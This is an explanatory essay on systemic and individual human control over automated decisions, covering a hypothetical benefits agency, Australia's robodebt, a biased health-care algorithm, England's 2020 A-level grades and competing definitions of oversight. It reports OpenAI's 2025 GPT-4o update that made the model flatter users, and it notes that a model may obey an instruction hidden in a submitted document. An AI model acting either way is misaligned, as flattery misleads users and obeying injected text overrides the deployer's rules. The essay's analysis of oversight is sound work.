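# Systemic and individual human control over AI systems

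## What the two kinds of control are

Human control over an AI system is people's power to determine, correct or stop what the system does. It matters most where organisations use AI systems to make, or advise staff on, decisions about individuals, such as who receives a welfare benefit, gets a loan or is interviewed for a job. People can exercise this power at two levels.

Systemic control is human control over how a system treats all cases. People exercise it when they set the system's objective (what it should predict or maximise), prepare its data, choose which errors to tolerate, test it, monitor it and suspend it. Individual control is human control over the outcome of one case. A person exercises it by approving, changing or reversing a single decision, before or after it takes effect.

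Different people often hold the two kinds of control. A system's developer builds it and its deployer uses it on people, though one organisation can be both. The developer and deployer usually share the systemic choices. Individual control mostly belongs to the deployer's staff, or to a tribunal or court that hears an appeal.

### A refused claim

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 2,000 are irregular, meaning that the claimant has misstated something, by fraud or by mistake, and has no right to the payment. The other 98,000 are honest and correct. A model scores every claim from 0 to 100, giving higher scores to claims that look more like the irregular ones in the agency's old files. The agency picks a threshold, and the system flags any claim that scores above it. The agency's procedure could be to refuse flagged claims automatically or to hold them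 for a person to look at.

One claimant has two part-time jobs, and one of the employers filed its March wages in April, so the income on the claim differs from the tax record. The model scores the claim at 81, above the threshold of 70, so the claimant gets a refusal.

Months or years before this refusal, people decided that the model should predict irregularity, that it should learn from old investigation files, that a gap between declared and recorded income should be an input, and that the cut-off should be 70. Those decisions were all acts of systemic control. Nobody at the agency decided to refuse this claimant in particular. A reviewer examines individual cases and can change their outcomes, including this refusal. If the reviewer rings the employer, learns about the late filing and pays the claim, that decision is an override, meaning that it departs from the system's output.

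The override doesn't change the model, so the next claimant with a late-filing employer will get the same refusal. If the agency instead had its engineers make the model ignore one-month gaps, later claimants would benefit, but the original refusal would stand until somebody reopened it. The two levels also depend on each other. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, uses nearly the same example. It recommends that a welfare system alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income and, if necessary, hand the case over. The system can do this only if somebody has built in the hand-over, so a systemic choice determines whether a reviewer sees the claim at all.

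The refused claim was a false positive, a case that the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a case that it wrongly passes, such as an irregular claim that gets paid. Suppose that with the threshold at 70 the model flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 are irregular. The other 3,500 are honest claims, so they are false positives, and the remaining 500 irregular claims are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged, here 1,500 out of 5,000, or 30%. It is this low even though the model flags fewer than 4% of honest claims, because honest claims outnumber irregular ones by 49 to 1. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but usually more false negatives.

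At 30% precision, seven in ten flagged claims deserve payment, so a reviewer who confirms nearly every flag is probably not checking much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS concludes from it that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human had the final say.

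### Why a "human decision" is a matter of timing

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that it cannot be literally true that the refused claimant never got a human decision. He started from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and asked whether any such decisions exist.

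Huq's answer was no, because people are involved throughout. Engineers choose the type of model, judging which one suits the data. If it is a neural network, they also choose how many layers it has and how to connect them. People select the training data, clean it and write the labels. The data mostly records earlier human conduct, so old arrest records can carry police officers' assumptions about race into a new system. Once a system is running, staff moderate its results and maintain the underlying machinery.

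If any human contribution were enough, then every automated refusal would already be a human decision, and a demand for one would be empty. Huq therefore reads the demand as one about when the human acts: after the machine has encountered and classified a particular person. For someone holding a refusal letter, it is "cold comfort" that an engineer once calibrated the model. Huq compares this to the lawyer's distinction between a rule, which has its content before anyone acts, and a standard, which gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what a person did. (Whether people have a general right to a decision timed in this way is a further question, and Huq's answer to that is also no.)

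The argument from timing seems right. Its points about design and upkeep become weaker as software takes over engineering work, a change Huq allowed for, but somebody still has to decide to use the system on benefit claims.

The two kinds of control differ in how many claims an action affects, not only in when it happens. If the agency's managers raise the threshold in July, after the model has classified some 50,000 people, they are still exercising systemic control, because the change affects every claim from then on. A reviewer who acts on a single claim is exercising individual control.

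### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Before automation, the official who handled a file had most of the practical say over it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to this discretion, the room an official has to choose, in the administration of Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

Officials used to judge applicants for student grants one at a time, and they knew many of the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the earlier steps. By the early 1980s an officer could accept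 or reject the computer's proposal, but in practice pressed a button to accept it. Under a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Traffic fines changed in the same way in 1990. A camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computers sent out the fine. No official considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed, first to the public prosecutor. The prosecutor also had less discretion than before. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law did not permit this.

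Bovens and Zouridis call the old grants office a street-level bureaucracy and its 1986 successor a screen-level one. When they wrote, applicants were starting to enter their own data and the form clerks were disappearing. The agency was becoming what they call a system-level bureaucracy, where staff build and connect systems and nobody handles ordinary cases.

Someone still had to turn the statute into a program and decide what its vague terms meant. The discretion that caseworkers had lost passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. In the student grants system, they coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the code affects every student to whom the provision applies, whereas an official with odd views about sewing affected only the students whose files that official handled. The travel expenses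 case also shows that a court can correct a systemic choice, although only after somebody brings a challenge.

The thesis is explicitly limited to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Later research reviewed in a follow-up, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), found that some discretion survives at the front line in a concealed form. Staff who enter information into a system can still influence its output.

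According to the follow-up, the shift had gone far enough that a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. These programs did calculations on stored data and nobody would have called them AI, so the shift does not depend on machine learning. Civil servants handled the remaining cases, but software had largely picked them, for instance by tagging a tax return as a fraud risk. The software could also limit what staff could undo. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

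Formally, ministers and senior managers control all this, since new applications and new links between databases need their approval. How much they control in practice is less clear, and the follow-up calls for research on that question.

### The loop labels

Most writing on AI policy describes the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the process that runs from data to decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". This is close to individual control, but a person can be involved in a decision without having the power to change it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price adopt the definition because most regulators think in those terms, but they call it problematic because people affect these systems in many other ways.

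A human on the loop supervises a system that decides by itself, and can step in. The survey study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes being in the loop from being on it by how much authority the human has. A human in the loop keeps the primary power to decide, while a human on the loop can correct what the AI decides. The people whose design choices shape an AI product exercise systemic control, and the legal article *Humans Outside the Loop* places them outside the loop.

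The term "on the loop" covers both kinds of control. A supervisor at the benefits agency exercises individual control by pulling one doubtful refusal out of the queue, and systemic control by halting the model after noticing that refusals have doubled overnight.

The term "in the loop" is also used loosely. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements that go by that name, using a model from the theory of computation in which a machine can query an outside source, here the human. In the arrangement with the least human involvement, the human only monitors, and the machine computes its answer without any queries. In the second, the machine makes a single query at the end, and the human's reply becomes the output. In the one with the most involvement, the machine can query the human repeatedly and use the replies in its computation.

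### Gates, switches and the word "oversight"

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes keeping the loop labels but defining them by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop, and their role is constitutive, if no decision can be made without their contribution. The human is on the loop, and their role is corrective, if the process produces a decision by default but the human can prevent, modify or override it.

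The reviewer is a gate if the agency sends no refusal until the reviewer has signed it, and a switch if refusals go out after 48 hours unless the reviewer blocks them. The two jobs might feel similar from day to day, but when the reviewer is off sick, refusals pile up if the reviewer is a gate and all go out unread if the reviewer is a switch.

A reviewer whose signature is required is a gate even if they sign without reading. Baum and Laux therefore argue that being in the loop does not amount to oversight. They define an overseer as someone who has a corrective role and is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. One person can be both gate and overseer, but Baum and Laux think this is hard to do well because someone who helps run a process lacks critical distance from it. One remedy they suggest is to have a separate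 person review the overall pattern of decisions.

Their corrective role covers both systemic and individual control, and the line between the two roughly follows their classification of corrections by timing. Synchronous correction can change an output before it takes effect. Asynchronous correction, such as a weekly audit, changes how the system behaves later. Anticipatory correction sets limits before the system operates, and people can revise those limits after seeing how it behaves. A successful appeal fits awkwardly into this scheme because it changes a refusal that has already taken effect.

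*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead uses "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for what happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against them. Under these definitions, a reviewer who stops a wrong refusal before it is issued exercises control, and an official who reverses it on appeal performs oversight. The paper acknowledges that the distinction can shift depending on where management draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a quality inspector is either an automated process with oversight added or one larger system with a human in its loop.

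The EDPS uses "oversight" in nearly the opposite sense. Its paper focuses on real-time oversight, where an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect, and Manheim and Homewood would call that control.

Applied to the benefits agency, these schemes sort the same acts as follows:

| What someone at the agency does | Systemic or individual | Gate or switch | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
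| Chooses, before launch, what the model predicts | Systemic | Design, so neither | Control |
| Signs each refusal before it goes out | Individual | Gate | Control |
| Blocks a refusal within 48 hours | Individual | Switch, synchronous | Control |
| Reverses a refusal on appeal | Individual | Switch, with no clear place in time | Oversight |
| Audits a week's refusals, then moves the threshold | Systemic | Switch, asynchronous | Oversight that leads to control |
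| Suspends the model | Systemic | Switch | Either, depending on who acts and why |

Because the vocabulary is so unsettled, a promise of "human oversight" is of little use to a claimant until the agency explains which decisions a person can change, and when. Systemic and individual control differ in scope, so an appeal counts as individual control however late it comes. Monitoring and suspension count here as systemic control, even when one claimant's complaint prompted them. A manager who suspends the model stops it from flagging anyone, but the claimant whose employer filed late still needs a reviewer to reopen the claim.

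## Setting the objective

The first decision that led to the refused claim was to have the model predict irregularity. If that decision was wrong, better engineering only makes the system more accurate at the wrong task.

### The decision and its purpose

A score has no effect until managers decide what to do with it. They could refuse high-scoring claims, hold them for a check, or have someone phone the claimant to ask for a missing payslip. They also have to decide what the system is for. If the purpose is to stop payments to people who aren't entitled to them, predicting irregularity is a sensible start, and the agency can count its successes. Paying everyone the right amount would mean also looking for people the agency underpays, and a model built to find irregular claims isn't designed for that. This wider purpose is harder to measure but probably closer to why the benefit exists.

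Australia's government went wrong at this step in 2015, in the "robodebt" scandal. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how the process changed. Officials had long compared tax and welfare records to find discrepancies, and staff then investigated some of them. Under the new system, a discrepancy triggered a letter, and a recipient who didn't reply was issued a debt. The calculation assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which was often untrue. The law required officials to satisfy themselves that a debt existed, and a discrepancy alone was not enough for that. In effect, the government took a tool for deciding whom to investigate and used it to decide who owed money. It later agreed to repay more than A$750 million.

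### Whether prediction suits the decision

Caetano and colleagues recommend asking whether a task should use AI at all before asking how to build the system. They consider it critical to ask whether the organisation can measure how well the system meets its goal, define limits on its behaviour, and detect side effects. They advise caution when conditions change quickly, when people will need explanations, or when the underlying question is about cause and effect.

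Questions of cause and effect are easy to miss. In the mid-1990s, developers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. The model rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had admitted these patients immediately and watched them closely, so fewer of them died. The prediction was accurate for patients given the usual care, but would have been a terrible guide to whom to send home. The developers noticed the oddity, and doctors explained it before it did any harm.

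The benefits agency has two main alternatives to prediction. It could use a fixed rule and check every claim whose income differs from the tax record by more than a set amount. Claimants can understand and contest such a rule, but it catches only the kinds of irregularity the agency anticipated. Or it could check claims at random, which treats everyone alike and shows how common irregular claims are. But because only 2% of claims are irregular, 5,000 random checks would find about 100 of them, while the model's 5,000 flags include 1,500. This is a strong argument for using the model to choose which claims to check, but a much weaker one for using it to refuse claims, because the other 3,500 flagged claims come from honest claimants.

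### From outcome to proxy

The agency must next choose the outcome to predict. Suppose that 1,600 of its 2,000 irregular claims are mistakes costing €200 each on average, and 400 are frauds costing €3,000 each. The frauds are a fifth of the irregular claims but account for 79% of the money lost. A model that predicts any irregularity treats a small mistake and a large fraud equally, which makes sense if the agency wants correct files. A model that predicts money lost would direct staff to the frauds first. Predicting fraud itself depends on knowing what claimants intended, which old files may rarely establish.

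Whatever outcome the agency wants to predict, the model learns from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome. The agency's old investigation files are plentiful and cheap, but they show only what staff found in the claims they chose to open. Decisions that survived an appeal are more trustworthy but much rarer. A random audit would avoid the bias in whom staff chose to investigate, but it would take months of work.

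### Cost in place of need

A case from American health care shows how much the proxy can matter. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It uses the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

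Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, Black patients at the 97th percentile of its risk scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending. It predicted spending well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from care, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' needs. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the Black share of the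 automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was not a foolish choice. Insurers record it carefully, the programme existed partly to save money, and the rest of the industry used it too. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each predicted. This is what the top 3% of patients looked like under each:

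| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, at the price of finding fewer expensive patients. (A count of recorded conditions is still a proxy, and could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.)

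The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors, who had individual control over many enrolments, corrected far less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible for this result, but case-by-case judgment did not make up for the wrong objective.

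### Constraints, and a record of who chose them

People leave out limits that seem too obvious to state. Caetano and colleagues give the example of a grocer whose marketing system, built to maximise sales, promotes only unhealthy food. The benefits agency might forbid the use of nationality, cap the number of flags at what its reviewers can check, or bar any refusal that rests only on a one-month income gap. The agency can make a constraint absolute, which is easier to explain and verify, or attach a penalty for breaking it that the system trades off against its main goal. A penalty suits constraints such as limits on waiting times, where a small breach is tolerable.

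Constraints often reduce performance on the main measure. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of irregular claims found has little reason to add a constraint, so Caetano and colleagues advise leaders to require or reward constraints. They also concede that nobody can yet write a complete set of constraints, so the agency will have to add some after launch.

The last step is to write the choices down. The guide recommends a central register of each system's objectives, constraints and important design decisions. It places primary accountability on whoever had the power to delegate the decision to the system, usually the manager who would otherwise have assigned it to staff. Buying the system from a vendor doesn't change that. At the benefits agency, a useful entry would name the director who chose "any irregularity" over "money lost", give the reason and the known weaknesses, and set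 a date to review the choice. Later staff need the reason to tell whether the director considered the choice carefully or just took the convenient option.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. These included A levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and which universities use to select students. Roger Taylor, chair of the exams regulator Ofqual, later told the House of Commons Education Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2020) that Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them, with calculated grades as its third option. The education secretary chose calculated grades, and on 31 March directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years' as far as possible.

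There were real reasons for that aim. Teachers' own estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Pupils from earlier and later years would have competed against inflated grades, and pupils with strict teachers would have lost out to those with generous ones.

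Ofqual therefore asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils within each subject. Its model predicted the distribution of grades for each school and subject from past results there, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received grades from that distribution in rank order. In larger classes, the teacher's proposed grade did not affect the grade a pupil received. Where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teacher's grade.

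A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore get a lower grade than any teacher or examiner would have given. Ofqual knew this beforehand. One MP on the committee cited Ofqual's estimate that the problem affected about 0.2% of young people. Taylor said Ofqual had considered extra rules to catch anomalies, but had legal advice that these would involve arbitrary judgments, so it planned to rely on appeals.

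The problem also affected pupils who weren't outliers. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each had an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam, so a model that reproduces normal results has to give 200 of them a B. If nothing distinguishes the pupils, then on average 160 of those 200 would have earned an A, and 160 of the 800 given an A would have missed it, for a total of 320 wrong grades. Giving everyone an A would produce only 200 wrong grades but would inflate the national results. Teachers' rankings could reduce the 320 errors only to the extent that they predicted which pupils would miss an A. For these pupils, Ofqual's first stated aim of giving pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved conflicted with keeping the grade distribution stable.

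At its board meeting on 29 July, Ofqual (2020) recorded that the model would lower 39% of teachers' grades, leave 59% unchanged and raise 2%. In biology it would lower 51%. Ofqual also pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but this is not very reassuring because a student can lose a university place over one grade.

The EDPS's claim that the effect fell disproportionately on disadvantaged students seems too strong. The model did lower the grades teachers had given somewhat more for poorer pupils, but the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reports that gaps in final results between groups did not widen. There is a much stronger case that the model wronged individuals than that it wronged poorer pupils as a group.

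Outside experts had little power over any of this. The EDPS states that Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Ofqual's board minutes of 13 May differ slightly from this account (Ofqual, 2020). The board delegated final decisions on the model to an Ofqual executive, "in discussion with" the group's chair, Mike Cresswell, who also sat on the board. Cresswell therefore had a say, but the minutes give the group no veto. The Royal Statistical Society offered help and objected to the confidentiality terms. Taylor (2020) replied that the Society had misdescribed them. The advisers were helping to choose a method for an aim that the minister had already set, so more technical challenge might have produced a better model, but not a different objective.

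Pupils got their results on 13 August, and within four days the government had abandoned the calculated grades after a public outcry. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records that pupils instead received their teachers' grades, unless the calculated grade was higher. According to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, Taylor told the committee that a "better" algorithm would not have made the outcome much more acceptable. The experience of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland supports this, because they used different models and also reverted to the grades that schools had submitted. But all four nations' models relied to some extent on schools' past results, so their failure doesn't prove that every model would have failed.

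### Systems built on language models

Unlike the agency's scoring model, a language model that drafts refusal letters or answers claimants' questions has no single outcome to predict. People set its objective in several layers. The developer writes a policy describing how the model should behave. During training, people or other models rate its answers, and highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. The deployer then adds written instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives with each case.

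The ratings are also a proxy, and they can conflict with the written policy because users can like an answer that doesn't serve them well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's published policy, the Model Spec, already discouraged this. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, then withdrew the update.

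A written instruction is a weaker guarantee than a coded rule because nothing outside the model enforces it. Suppose the agency doesn't want to refuse any claim solely because of a one-month income gap. A programmer can write a check that runs the same way on every claim and blocks any such refusal. If the agency instead puts the rule in the system prompt, the model processes it together with the claimant's letter and everything it learned in training. The instruction makes compliance much more likely, but the model may misread it or give more weight to a conflicting instruction, including one hidden in a submitted document. If the model complied 99.5% of the time across 100,000 claims where the rule mattered, it would still break the rule 500 times.

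Coded rules can compare two dates, but they can't easily judge whether a letter explains a refusal clearly. A written instruction is often the only practical way to ask for a clear explanation. The agency can combine the two by having the model draft the decision and using ordinary code to block forbidden refusals. Even then, if the model extracts the wrong month from a payslip, the code will apply the rule to the wrong month.

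### Signs of a badly chosen objective

Some warning signs are visible before a public failure:

- People with the same score differ in what the organisation actually cares about. Checking this requires a measure other than the one the model predicts, since the hospital algorithm looked fair when judged by cost.
- Two defensible outcomes select very different people. The agency could train a second model to predict money lost and see how many of its 5,000 flags overlap with the first model's.
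- The only reason anyone can give for the proxy is that the data was available.
- Reviewers keep overriding the system for the same reason. A few overrides for late-filing employers may be bad luck, but hundreds suggest that the model is finding payroll delays instead of irregular claims.
- The measured results look good while people who know the work find the outputs odd. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements and user tests looked positive.

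## Selecting and cleaning the data

Once the benefits agency has chosen an outcome to predict, it needs old claims to train the model and current records, such as tax and payroll data, to score each new claim. Even seemingly clerical choices in preparing this data, such as how to handle a blank field or a misspelt employer name, can determine whose claims are refused.

### Choosing sources and matching records

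The agency has to judge whether each source records the right thing, for the right period, about everyone who claims. Tax data may accurately record a year's pay without showing which month someone earned it in. Seasonal and casual workers suffer most from that mismatch. Staff can find it by comparing tax records with payslips for a few hundred claims.

Next, the agency has to decide which tax record belongs to which claimant. If the two files share no identity number, it has to use names, birth dates and addresses. A strict matching rule misses people who have married, moved or spelled their name two ways, while a loose rule matches claimants to strangers' records. Even if 99.8% of matches are right, 200 of the agency's 100,000 claims have somebody else's income attached. If all 200 produced a flag, they would make up 4% of the 5,000 flags.

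Huq describes the case of an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check based on web data wrongly flagged her. Nobody noticed the mistake until one person looked into the result. An agency can look for such mistakes before launch by checking a random sample of matches by hand, with extra cases from groups whose names often change or have several spellings.

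### Duplicate and missing entries

When an employer files the same wages under both its trading name and its legal name, one job can look like two. If the agency keeps both entries, an honest claimant appears to have hidden half their income. If it deletes one entry from every similar-looking pair, it also removes some real second jobs. The agency can find many errors of both kinds by comparing the sum of the entries with the claimant's yearly tax total.

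Missing values can be hard to spot. *BoostClean* (2017), a paper on automated data cleaning, gives the example of one dataset that marks them as "-999", "EMPTY" or "none". Software that reads "-999" as a number will record, for example, an income of minus 999. Each dataset in the paper needed between one and seven custom rules just to catch the obvious errors.

After finding the gaps, the benefits agency can drop the incomplete claims, mark the missing values as unknown, or fill in estimates, which statisticians call imputation. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that dropping or altering incomplete records can substantially change how fair a model is, because gaps are often not random. In the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness research, about 6% of records lack both the type of employer and the occupation, which suggests a common cause. Claimants without payslips may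 be the ones whose employers went bankrupt. If the agency drops them, the model learns only from people with complete paperwork and then scores everyone. The agency can train the model with and without the incomplete claims to see whose scores change.

An estimate can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Average income is fine for forecasting a budget, but not for deciding that particular people owe money, which is how Australia's government used it.

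### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's data showed what each employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. In the Robodebt scheme, the Department of Human Services filled in the missing fortnightly figures by dividing the total evenly across the fortnights, using a simple formula called income averaging that involved no machine learning.

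A person might study from July to December, earning nothing and properly receiving a benefit, then work from January to June and earn A$26,000, but the employer reports the whole financial year as the period of work.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings | A$1,000 | None |

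Averaging gives the right yearly total but the wrong income for all 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The averaged income would reduce it by A$400 a fortnight, creating a false debt of A$5,200 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme's 10% penalty would raise the debt to A$5,720.

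Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy why it was unlikely to do so for people without standard full-time hours. It works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but this is still a terrible result for a method meant to establish what people owe.

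Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but sparingly and often with the recipient's agreement. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detailed pay information. Robodebt removed most of this work and set out to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files officers had reviewed in a year.

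Recipients now had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots about 60% of recipients did not respond, and under the scheme the yearly income of people who did not respond was averaged. Others logged in and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, but were not warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

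The officers had supplied the missing data by finding out what people had earned in particular fortnights. Without them, the department had only the average to use whenever a recipient didn't supply the details. The scheme also covered far more files than those most likely to contain a real overpayment.

Restoring human review was not enough to fix the process. In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister restored a manual step before averaging. The Attorney-General's Department reports that averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years. Staff who approve the same formula add little unless they also get the payslips.

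Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaged income alone could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It changed this practice only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The commission also knew of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

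In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials in another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Commission lacked admissible evidence, so it referred neither person for prosecution.

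In June the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people had registered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who asked for an individual assessment won't start receiving payments until mid-2028.

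### Creating labels

A model trained on old claims also needs each one labeled as regular or irregular. The agency's labels come from investigations, so they reflect whom investigators chose to check as well as who broke the rules.

Suppose that 20,000 of last year's 100,000 claims came from people with more than one job, and that 2% of claims were irregular both in this group and in the rest. Investigators suspected that people with several jobs hide income, so they opened 10% of those claims and only 2% of the rest, choosing at random within each group. They correctly identified every irregular claim they opened.

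| | More than one job | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Irregular claims | 400 | 1,600 |
| Claims investigators opened | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Irregular claims they found | 40 | 32 |
| Irregular claims found, as a share of all claims | 0.2% | 0.04% |

If the agency labels every unopened claim as regular, people with several jobs will look five times as risky as everyone else, even though the two groups are equally honest. The model will then flag more of them, which harms people like the claimant with two part-time jobs and a late-filing employer. Reviewers will find more irregular claims among people with several jobs, and next year's labels will seem to confirm that they are riskier.

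Training only on opened claims would solve the problem in this example, because investigators found that 2% of them were irregular in both groups. This works only because the investigators chose which claims to open at random within each group. If they had opened other people's claims only after a tip-off, those files would contain unusually many irregular claims, and the bias would be reversed.

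A random audit of 1,000 claims from each group can settle the question. The agency should find about 20 irregular claims in each sample. If people with several jobs were five times as risky, and the overall rate were still 2%, it would find about 56 in their sample and 11 in the other.

Labels can also be plainly wrong, for example if an investigator mistook a late filing for hidden income and nobody corrected the file after an appeal. Having a second person relabel a sample without seeing the original labels shows how often this happens. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a literature review, distinguishes between repairing labels and changing the learning algorithm to tolerate wrong ones. Changing the algorithm takes less work, but probably works better for scattered mistakes than for errors that consistently affect one group.

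### Excluding and reweighting records

Some old claims may not belong in the training data, perhaps because the benefit rules have since changed. Outliers are harder to judge. A record showing eleven employers in one year may contain a typing error, or it may correctly describe a supply teacher. If the agency deletes all such records, the model will have no examples of people with unusual working lives, and its scores for them will be unreliable. Staff can detect this problem by comparing the make-up of the data before and after the deletions, and by testing the model on the deleted records.

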